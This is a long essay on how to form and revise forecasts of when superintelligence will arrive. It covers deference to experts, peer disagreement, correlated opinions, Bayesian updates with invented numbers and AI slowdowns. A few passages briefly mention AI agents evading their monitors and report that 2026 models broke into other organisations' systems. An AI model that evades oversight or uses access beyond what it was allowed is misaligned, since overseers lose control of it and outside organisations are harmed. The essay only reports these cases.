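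Adding a third story doesn't make the sample fair. People remember Wright and Rutherford because events contradicted them so quickly. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 inventions and are right about 950 of them. The other 50 could fill a book, and a reader who knew only that book would think experts are always wrong. To find out how often experts misjudge their field, someone would have to collect their predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

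Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) makes the same complaint about stories of lone thinkers who turned out to be right. Following the experts goes badly when the maverick is right, but mavericks are wrong much more often. Lewis thinks that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus resemble venture capitalists, in that they do better than chance but most of their bets still fail.

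### Two kinds of opinion

In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) distinguishes an independent impression from an all-things-considered view, which people often confuse. An independent impression is what someone would believe if they ignored what other people believe, though they may still use other people's arguments. An all-things-considered view also takes into account what others believe and how trustworthy they seem.

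A person can consistently hold one estimate based on their own evidence and another that also accounts for other people's views. An engineer might say, "From what I've seen, I'd give superintelligence a 60% chance by 2032, but people I respect think that's far too high, so my actual figure is 35%."

When people report the second kind of opinion as if it were the first, their group counts some evidence twice. In an example from Lewis, Adam, Beatrice and Charlie assess a claim, and their independent impressions are 80%, 40% and 40%, which average 53%. But suppose Beatrice hears Adam's figure first, splits the difference and announces 60%. Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. Half of Beatrice's announced figure came from Adam, so Charlie's average gives Adam's impression three times the weight of Beatrice's.

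The error grows as people pass the figures on. If Charlie now announces 60% too, a newcomer who averages the three announcements gets 67%, even though nobody has lied or found any new evidence.

People can remedy this by saying which kind of opinion they are giving. Aird tries to do this, and makes decisions using the all-things-considered view. Lewis adds that the independent impression is usually more useful to publish, because other people can combine it with their own.

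It can be hard to separate one's own impression from a view that defers to other people. One reader of Forethought's essay on timelines gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The reader said such figures were usually somewhat closer to a view without deference, but that the two were hard to separate after so many conversations with other people. *Independent impression*, a wiki entry on the history of the term, records a related worry from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago, it isn't clear which of them has an impression and which is relying on somebody else.

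### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers have argued for decades about what to do when an epistemic peer, meaning an equally capable person with the same evidence, reaches a different conclusion.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that when two people who consider themselves equally good judges disagree, each should give both opinions equal weight. Suppose two friends watch a long series of horse races. They think they are equally good at seeing which horse wins, and nobody tells them the official results. If one friend is 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she will believe she was right in about 70 of them and conclude that she is the better judge. But she has learned only that they disagreed, which can't show who was right. Elga infers that she should have been 50% confident each time.

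In an example of what this view permits, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. In the past each has been right about half the time when they disagreed, so each should now think the two answers about equally likely. The first friend can't argue that the answer is $43 and so the other must be wrong, because that assumes the point in dispute. Any reason for trusting one answer more must be independent of the calculation, such as one friend having drunk more wine.

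If the second friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the first could reasonably ignore it. Checking that a share is smaller than the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second friend evidently didn't check. By the same standard, a forecaster may discount a colleague who last tried an AI model in 2024, but not one who merely gives a date that seems too late.

Thomas Kelly, the best-known critic of equal weight, at first defended a much more steadfast position. As Elga describes it, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion even when a peer disagrees. *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (Kelly 2010) defends a more moderate position, the Total Evidence View. On this view, a peer's disagreement counts as evidence alongside the evidence both people assessed, and a reasonable opinion has to fit all of it.

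Kelly objects that equal weight can turn bad reasoning into a supposedly reasonable belief. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of superintelligence by some date, but two forecasters misread it and give 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they will settle on 80%, and the procedure doesn't require them to re-examine the evidence.

This is a strong objection to averaging as a complete method. It helps less during a disagreement, because a forecaster who has misread the evidence feels just as sure as one who has read it correctly. Christensen compares the situation to two watches of the same make that show 4:10 and 4:20. The one on my wrist isn't more likely to be right because it is mine. Forecasters can still take from Kelly the habit of looking at the evidence again when they learn of a disagreement, before they adjust their number.

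### Nobody knows who the peers are

All these arguments work best when everyone can tell who the peers are. Diners can judge each other by how past bills were settled, but forecasters of superintelligence have no settled cases to go by. Elga counts two people as peers if they are equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree, but he offers no method for finding out whether they are, and calls the question huge and difficult.

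He explains why equal weight wouldn't force people to abandon every controversial opinion. People who disagree about one controversial question usually disagree about related ones too. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 and someone who expects it after 2055 probably also disagree about whether chip shortages will slow research, what benchmark scores mean and how far to trust the laboratories. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, so neither counts the other as a peer, and equal weight doesn't require either to change their forecast.

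That rescues the theory but creates a serious problem, because each camp can then ignore the other on exactly the questions where the whole camp may have gone wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson, whose book is the subject of Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, accepts the opposite result. It is hard to tell who is better placed in everyday disputes, and he is willing to suspend judgement. A forecaster can't quite suspend judgement, because any plan for the future implies some probability, but they can spread that probability over more years.

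Lewis takes the most modest position. He thinks people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other peer, and should nearly always adopt the view that an idealised group of experts would hold. But they must first decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would have denied that a bomb thousands of times as powerful as existing ones was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. For AI, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI at around 2050, while AI Digest's readers put a broadly similar milestone at 2030, so the choice of group largely determines the date.

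Lewis admits that choosing the experts can require so much knowledge of the subject that it hardly counts as deference. He suggests looking at which of two groups of experts changes its mind when they talk, or at what a third party with access to both decides to do. In the 1940s, for example, governments that could consult both kinds of expert funded atomic research.

He also suggests dividing a question into parts and deferring on each separately, which is more useful for AI. Astronomers once dismissed space travel as impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration a rocket would need, but they weren't experts on whether anyone could produce it. An AI forecaster can likewise defer to chip engineers on the supply of chips, and to economists on how badly a shortage would hold back a process that needs both chips and labour. Neither group has special authority on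 whether AI can learn to choose good experiments. The forecaster still has to decide how the parts fit together, and their own view matters most there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects modesty of this kind. He thinks people should use everything they know about their own accuracy, including how they have trained their judgement and how their past predictions turned out. The modest person ignores most of that and considers only the reliability of people who *think* they reason well. Yudkowsky compares this to dreaming. Most dreamers don't realise that they are asleep, and people sleep for about a third of their lives. Someone who considered only that they didn't seem to be dreaming would have to give a one-in-three chance that they were asleep, but people who are awake have much better evidence than that.

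He also points out that advocates of modesty make exceptions. Most people in the world believe in God, and many of these advocates don't, so they must be trusting their own judgement somewhere. Lewis replies partly by giving theism a probability of about 10%, because highly informed people tend to be atheists and most believers did not reach their belief independently. This answer is consistent, but reaching it takes a good deal of personal judgement.

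Another problem with modesty is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject Lewis's strong version, so a modest person apparently ought to reject it too. Lewis exempts the principle of modesty from its own demands and concedes that this is inelegant. Christensen argues in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026) that someone can rationally keep forming modest beliefs while doubting that modesty is the correct theory.

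Yudkowsky is right that a verified record should count for more than a general resemblance to overconfident people. But nobody has such a record on the timing of superintelligence. People on every side of the dispute are left mostly with a feeling of having thought harder than the others. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that a careless person who looks for a reason to dismiss the physicists will always find one, whether or not anything is wrong with the physics.

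### How many opinions are there?

Deferring to a crowd makes sense because individual mistakes tend to cancel. If 100 people guess the number of sweets in a jar, and their errors are unrelated, the average of their guesses is typically ten times as accurate as a single guess. Averaging doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

Suppose each forecaster's error has two parts, one that everybody shares and one that is their own. The correlation *r* is the shared part's fraction of the variance, which is the usual measure of how widely errors spread. Averaging *n* forecasts divides the variance of the individual part by *n* and leaves the shared part untouched. As a fraction of one forecaster's variance, what remains is

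r + (1 − r)/n

An average of *m* completely independent forecasts would leave 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 opinions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 50 ÷ 25.5, or about two.

| Number of opinions | Worth, if r = 0 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
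| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the group from 50 to 100 raises it only from 1.96 to 1.98. A single forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's would raise it by one whole opinion, provided that whoever combines the forecasts gives that person enough weight.

The formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors, not the answers, of every pair are equally correlated. Two forecasters may agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are copying each other. To measure *r* properly we would need many similar questions with known answers, and for superintelligence there are none. Any value is therefore a guess based on how much the forecasters have in common.

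### Where timelines come from

Clarke (2022) wrote in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that many people in the AI safety community would readily give an AI timeline, but few seemed to have worked one out. Clarke worried that they were all adjusting to each other's timelines as if these were independent, when the knowledge behind them came from perhaps ten people.

One reader recalled, for example, that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. Asked why, they said that clever people they trusted believed it. Some of those clever people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so the information they passed on was good. But a listener who counted each person as a separate confirmation would have been far too confident, because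 together they amounted to only one.

Clarke then surveyed 91 users of two online forums about whom they deferred to most on AI timelines (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). The most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and "myself", each given at least twice as often as any of the others. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions.

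The survey partly supports the worry. A few names dominated, but Clarke found more variety than expected, and more people who relied on their own view. Some of the less prominent people on the list may have been deferring to the famous ones, which would mean there were fewer independent sources than the list suggests. Some respondents may also have said "myself" because it sounds better. Anyone could take part, so the answers don't represent the whole community, let alone everybody who forecasts AI.

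People can also defer to a speaker when they are given arguments. A reader of Clarke's first post pointed out that someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker has also selected which reasons to give. If a speaker knows five good arguments for an early date and five for a late one, but mentions only the first five, the listener can assess each of them correctly and still end up with a badly skewed view.

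In late 2026, the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Cotra all published new forecasts that drew on METR's report on Anthropic. They reason in different ways, so their forecasts together count for more than a single opinion. But if METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is badly wrong, several prominent forecasts will be wrong together. A reader who has already adjusted for the report shouldn't adjust again in full each time another forecaster cites it.

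### What a group loses when everyone defers

A crowd is worth following only if its members contribute something of their own. So even if deferring usually makes each person more accurate, it would be a problem if everyone did it.

A comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a simulation of people who guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person's guess is a weighted average of their own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more they defer to the crowd, the more slowly it approaches the right answer, because early observations keep too much weight. After 100 people, the first person's observation should make up 1% of the average, but it works out to 11% if everyone gives the crowd half the weight, and about 66% if they give it 90%. In the 90% case, the other 99 people's observations together count for only about half as much as the first person's.

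Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, economists whose experiments a reader of Clarke's post cites, produced something similar in the laboratory. They asked people to guess which of two urns was in use. Two-thirds of the balls were one colour in the first urn and the other colour in the second. Each person privately saw one ball and then announced a guess aloud. If the first two people name the same urn, the third does best to agree with them, even if the third ball suggests the other urn. Everyone after that is in the same position, so from the third person on, nobody's own ball affects what they announce. The first two balls both suggest the wrong urn one time in nine, and the whole group can then be confident in the wrong answer.

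Groups can overlook information that only some members have, even when they meet to discuss it. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate clearly had the most good points. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups the experimenters divided up the information, so that each student saw only a few of the best candidate's good points but all of the bad ones. The four students together still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

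The students could have pooled what they knew, but they mostly talked about what they already had in common. Probability explains much of this. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all four then comes up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. Shared facts come up more often, and they seem more convincing because several people mention them.

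Forecasting superintelligence could be a hidden profile, in which different people hold different pieces of the relevant evidence. One engineer may know that a promising training method failed at large scale, a security official may know that an AI agent evaded its monitors, and a biologist may have noticed that models have suddenly become good at designing experiments. If each of them looks up the median forecast and repeats it, the forecast won't reflect what they know. Confidentiality makes this worse, because the engineer and the official may not be free to speak.

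Stasser and Titus designed their experiment so that the shared facts favored the wrong candidate. In ordinary life the shared facts often favor the right choice, and the private ones would not change it. The experiment shows how a group can lose decisive evidence, but not how often the evidence groups lose would have changed their decision.

Some people conclude that it is better to act on independent impressions too. One reader of Aird's essay argued that if everyone did so, the community's work would be spread across many possible futures instead of concentrated on the most popular one. Aird partly disagrees, because people differ in what they are good at, and someone well suited to one problem shouldn't drop it just because another seems more important to them. For forecasts, it is sensible to share one's independent impression and the evidence behind it, but to make plans using one's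 all-things-considered view.

### When a partial view should move the estimate

Someone who starts from other people's forecasts has to ask what their own evidence adds. Most of it adds nothing and shouldn't move the estimate, because the forecasters already know it or because it would look the same whether superintelligence was near or far. Evidence that is new to the forecasters but has several plausible explanations should move the estimate a little. Evidence should move it a lot only if it is new to the forecasters, would be much more likely if superintelligence were near than if it were far (or vice versa), and has survived a competent person's attempt to explain it away.

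In these invented cases, each person starts from a published forecast of a 30% chance of superintelligence within five years. The third column is the probability of the evidence if superintelligence arrives within five years, divided by the probability of the same evidence if it doesn't.

| What the person has seen | New to the forecasters? | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's chatbot gets a tax question wrong | No | 1 | 30% |
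| A reader finds a fifth article about METR's report | No | 1 | 30% |
| An official learns that an AI agent evaded its monitors | Yes | 1.3 | 36% |
| A researcher sees an unreleased model complete several long research projects alone | Yes | 5 | 68% |
| A researcher learns that the laboratory's largest training run brought almost no improvement | Yes | 0.4 | 15% |

METR's report has a ratio of 1 only because the published forecast already includes the report. For a reader who started from an older figure, only the first of the five articles would be new evidence.

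The jump to 68% needs the most caution. Lewis observes that most people who think they have private evidence against a consensus are mistaken, often because the experts already know about the evidence and consider it weak. He recommends estimating what the experts would think if they saw it and, where possible, showing it to them. If they barely react, the evidence was probably weaker than it seemed.

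A researcher bound by confidentiality can't publish the result, but can still allow for the chance of having misread it. Suppose the ratio of 5 came from a 50% chance of seeing such projects succeed if superintelligence is near and a 10% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that, without a real success, something else, such as unrecorded help from colleagues, would give the same impression 20% of the time. The two chances become 60% and 28%, the ratio falls to about 2.1, and the new estimate is 48% instead of 68%. If a colleague who wasn't involved then checks the records and finds no such help, the researcher can move most of the way back to 68%. But if 30 other people at the laboratory watched the same projects and were equally impressed, their agreement adds very little, because they all saw the same thing.

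## Writing the estimate down and revising it

Suppose an adviser to a finance ministry has to write down the chance that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2028. She first needs a threshold that others can test, so she picks ten large fields of professional work, including law, engineering, medical diagnosis and economic policy. In each field, an AI system working alone does the same tasks as the best human teams an examiner can recruit. Expert judges compare the results without knowing who produced which. AI crosses the threshold if the judges prefer its work at least 90% of the time in at least nine of the ten fields.

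She finds three views of AI progress plausible. In the first, AI already does a lot to speed up AI research and will keep speeding it up. In the second, progress stays fast, but slow experiments and a shortage of chips stop it accelerating much further. In the third, present methods lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning after training, and nobody will supply it soon. She estimates the chance of crossing the threshold under each view, and weights each estimate by how likely she thinks the view is to be right. All her numbers are invented:

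| View | Chance by the end of 2028 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research keeps accelerating | 60% | 0.4 | 24 points |
| Bottlenecks hold it back | 25% | 0.4 | 10 points |
| Something essential is missing | 5% | 0.2 | 1 point |
| Combined estimate | | 1.0 | 35% |

The same method gives her estimates for other dates. If the three views give 85%, 60% and 20% by the end of 2035, her estimate is 62%. If they give 95%, 85% and 55% by the end of 2060, it is 83%. Her median is therefore in the early 2030s, but she leaves a 17% chance that superintelligence comes after 2060 or never.

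### What moves the answer

She then changes one thing at a time and recalculates the figure for 2028:

| Change | Chances under the three views | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 25%, 5% | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 35% |
| Easier threshold: a Superhuman AI Researcher | 80%, 45%, 10% | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 52% |
| Harder threshold: beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts | 30%, 8%, 1% | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 15% |
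| More weight on acceleration | 60%, 25%, 5% | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 44% |
| More weight on a missing ingredient | 60%, 25%, 5% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 24% |

The estimate varies by 37 points depending on the threshold and by 20 depending on the weights. These numbers are invented, and with different ones the weights could make the larger difference. She can choose the threshold that fits the ministry's decision, but she needs evidence to settle the weights.

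The table also helps her decide what to study. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the third view to the first adds 5.5 points to her estimate, because those views are 55 points apart. Raising the third view's own figure from 5% to 8% adds only 0.6 of a point. She will learn more from evidence about which view is right than from refining the figure within any one view.

### Broad timelines, or early ones

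Toby Ord argues in the Forethought essay that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution. His own is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126.

One of Ord's reasons for giving a wide range is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that the people outside it see more clearly, but if both are equally good judges, the others will be closer to the truth half the time. Another reason is that the forecasters' own distributions are broad. The leading estimates that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 all had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a broad distribution earlier in 2026 for when AI will match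 top experts at virtually everything: 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord wrote before METR published its report on Anthropic in November. People who now favour an earlier and narrower distribution say METR has measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters previously had to guess. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, Mother Jones reports. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an avalanche "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher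 by the end of 2028.

Bayes' theorem shows how strong the new evidence has to be. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, or odds of one to nine. To raise that to 50%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Evidence only three times as likely would raise it to 25%. If that evidence didn't favour any later date over another, Ord's median would become just two or three years earlier, and the interval would still stretch into the next century.

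Advocates of an early, narrow range have to show that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, that the acceleration will continue once AI has taken over the easier research tasks, and that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to work requiring judgement. If each claim independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 34%. The third claim looks weakest, given Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI.

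Advocates of a broad range of dates have to show that the people who expect late dates have considered the new evidence and can still name an obstacle that would take decades to overcome. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since people may go on disagreeing whatever the evidence is. The advocates should also be able to describe a result that would narrow their range.

The evidence of late 2026 seems to me to support earlier dates more clearly than it supports a narrow range. Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress, gives one reason to keep the range wide, which is that a small change in the acceleration of an exponential curve can change the date dramatically.

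### If somebody slows it down

The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but both leading companies had deliberately slowed some of their work by then.

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, and that new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. The 11-day pause in September went further, and OpenAI says it had "a real competitive cost".

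Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects, and that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay may be the one Anthropic disclosed in its October share filing. In that filing, Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

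Delays of this length hardly change a forecast. If the adviser spreads her 35% evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, and every leading company loses six weeks, her estimate falls by about two percentage points.

Lasting rules could matter much more. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would probably be defined partly by pretraining loss, and developers could pass them only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. To pass the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) discusses this suggestion alongside the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar.

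A waiting period would slow AI most when it was improving fastest. If each generation of models takes six months to build the next, a wait of two or three months cuts the pace by a quarter to a third. If automation has shortened the cycle to two months, the same wait cuts the pace by half or more. Companies could reduce the effect by continuing their research with older models.

Whether any such rule will exist depends on politics. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September. But President Trump rejected it, and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown wasn't going to happen.

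The adviser can treat her 35% as the chance if nobody slows AI down, and estimate the chance of a slowdown separately. Suppose she gives a serious slowdown a 30% chance, and thinks it would reduce the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028 to 15%. Her overall estimate is 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 15%, or 29%.

She also has to define a serious slowdown in advance, or she could blame any failed forecast on the latest pause. She might require every company that makes the best models to stop training more capable ones for at least three months in total. Neither OpenAI's 11-day pause nor Anthropic's six-week pause would then count.

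### Forecasts that help to defeat themselves

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing AI progress because he expected it to be rapid. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If governments and companies took his advice, those abilities would arrive later than forecast, and his warning might look foolish because they had acted on it.

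The same could happen to the adviser. Suppose her report alarms enough ministers to raise the chance of a serious slowdown from 30% to 60%. Her overall estimate falls from 29% to 23%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. Her two conditional estimates, 35% without a slowdown and 15% with one, stay the same. If she publishes both, readers can later judge her by the one whose condition came true.

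Forecasts can also help fulfil themselves. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target the whole industry planned around. A widely believed forecast of early superintelligence could attract the money and researchers that make it come true.

### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

People can explain almost any result after the event as what they expected all along. The adviser guards against this by listing some possible observations and writing down how likely each would be under her three views. Here are four, with a deadline of June 2027, again using invented numbers:

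| Observation | Chance under the three views | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors find a laboratory's models improving three times as fast as before late 2025 | 70%, 20%, 10% | 50% | 26% |
| AI agents complete most software projects lasting several weeks without help | 90%, 60%, 20% | 43% | 20% |
| A new model sets a record on a combined benchmark index | 98%, 95%, 90% | 36% | 23% |
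| A laboratory discloses that its largest training run brought little improvement | 2%, 10%, 25% | 18% | 37% |

To get the first row, she multiplies each view's weight by the chance of the observation under that view, which gives 0.28, 0.08 and 0.02. She divides each of these by their total to get new weights of about 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05, then uses those weights to average the original chances of 60%, 25% and 5%, which gives 50%. Each row starts again from 35%.

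Her possible revised estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to her current estimate. She gives the first observation a 38% chance, and 0.38 × 50% + 0.62 × 26% is about 35%. Someone who would raise their estimate after a fast result but wouldn't lower it after a slow one either has set the current estimate too low or isn't treating the result as evidence.

A new benchmark record barely changes her estimate, because all three views predict one. The absence of disclosed failures also barely changes it, because laboratories rarely publish their failures.

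No observation in the table can raise her estimate above 60%, because even the most aggressive view gives only that much. If AI progresses faster than all three views allow, she will have to rewrite the views, not just change their weights.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They say either would require forecasters to revise the assumptions behind long timelines. Forecasters can also use concrete criteria to test other people's forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's description of "powerful AI" more definite before explaining why its author doubts the date.

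The passing of time is evidence too. If the adviser had spread her 35% evenly over 2027 and 2028, and 2027 ended without superintelligence or any other relevant news, the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028 would fall to about 21%.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event before AGI will make everyone agree it is close. The essay draws on a 1960s experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while people filled in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those sitting alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten reported it when two actors in the room ignored it.

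Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gives evidence of a fire and also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. AI produces many surprising results, which are like smoke, but people who notice them can see others carrying on as normal and do the same. Anyone who waits for an equally clear signal about AI before acting may therefore never act.

Sarma and colleagues note that in the past few years AI passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single achievement caused a dramatic change in policy. They are wary of letting any indicator trigger a response automatically, because people dispute what a result means when it appears and the right response depends on circumstances.

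One reply is that AI will give plenty of warning even without an alarm. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would first speed up its own development slightly and only later dramatically, and that weaker systems would transform the world before the strongest ones existed. These early stages would warn outsiders only if laboratories didn't keep them secret.

Katja Grace, who led the largest survey of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 that a fire alarm is the wrong model for how the public comes to take AI seriously. People can also respond to evidence that builds up gradually and to each other's opinions.

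The events of 2026 fit Grace's reply better than a strict reading of Yudkowsky's argument, because companies evidently did react to warning signs. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents and reports that they widened support for a more cautious approach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in at Hugging Face as one of two reasons for stricter safeguards.

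But these incidents showed that AI was hard to control, not that superintelligence was near. They also failed to produce the general agreement that a fire alarm would, as the responses of Trump and Xi showed. Agreed capability limits would be an attempt to set up such an alarm in advance. If every laboratory accepted that a certain score required it to stop and prove its safeguards, none would have to be the first to decide that the danger justified stopping.

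### Signs of a bad estimate

The easiest fault to spot in an estimate is a single year with no threshold. Ord points out that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, so Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without the predicted events.

A range given as a number of years from now is also suspicious if it never changes. Someone who said "five to 20 years" in 2016 meant 2021 to 2036. If they still say it in 2026, they mean 2031 to 2046, and have made their forecast a decade later, perhaps without noticing. They may have a good reason, but they ought to be able to give it.

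Some people become certain *because* information is secret. One person thinks Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it proves that superintelligence is close. Another thinks no such evidence exists, because the company would have shown it to investors, but neither can know who is right. A sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Hidden evidence is usually a reason to widen the range of an estimate, and rarely a reason to move that range far in either direction.

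### "Nobody knows" and "nothing follows"

Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but that doesn't justify planning for whichever date one likes. Ord imagines a mayor who hears from experts that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, the mayor carries on as if it won't. The mayor is ignoring a 20% chance of disaster without contradicting the experts.

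Waiting for certainty doesn't work, because the uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events arrive. By then, Ord says, only the crudest responses will be left. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about unemployment. A government can wait until people lose their jobs before it pays extra benefits, but the laws and offices needed to pay those benefits take years to set up.

Preparing for an early date also has drawbacks. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and money spent on a remote danger isn't available for present ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. They prefer measures that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrived, such as making sure officials know how to test it.

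Uncertainty about timing also leaves some slow projects worth doing. Ord once thought there was no longer time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book would keep roughly 80% of its expected value. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events don't happen in 2027.

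The adviser's ministry is considering two measures. An emergency system for paying benefits would cost 1 billion and save 10 billion if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028. It is worth building if the chance of that is above 10%. All her estimates, from 15% to 52%, are higher, so the ministry can start now. A larger programme would cost 4 billion and save the same amount, so it is worth funding only if the chance is above 40%. Her estimates fall on both sides of 40%, and she should use her remaining time on this programme because a better estimate could still change the decision.
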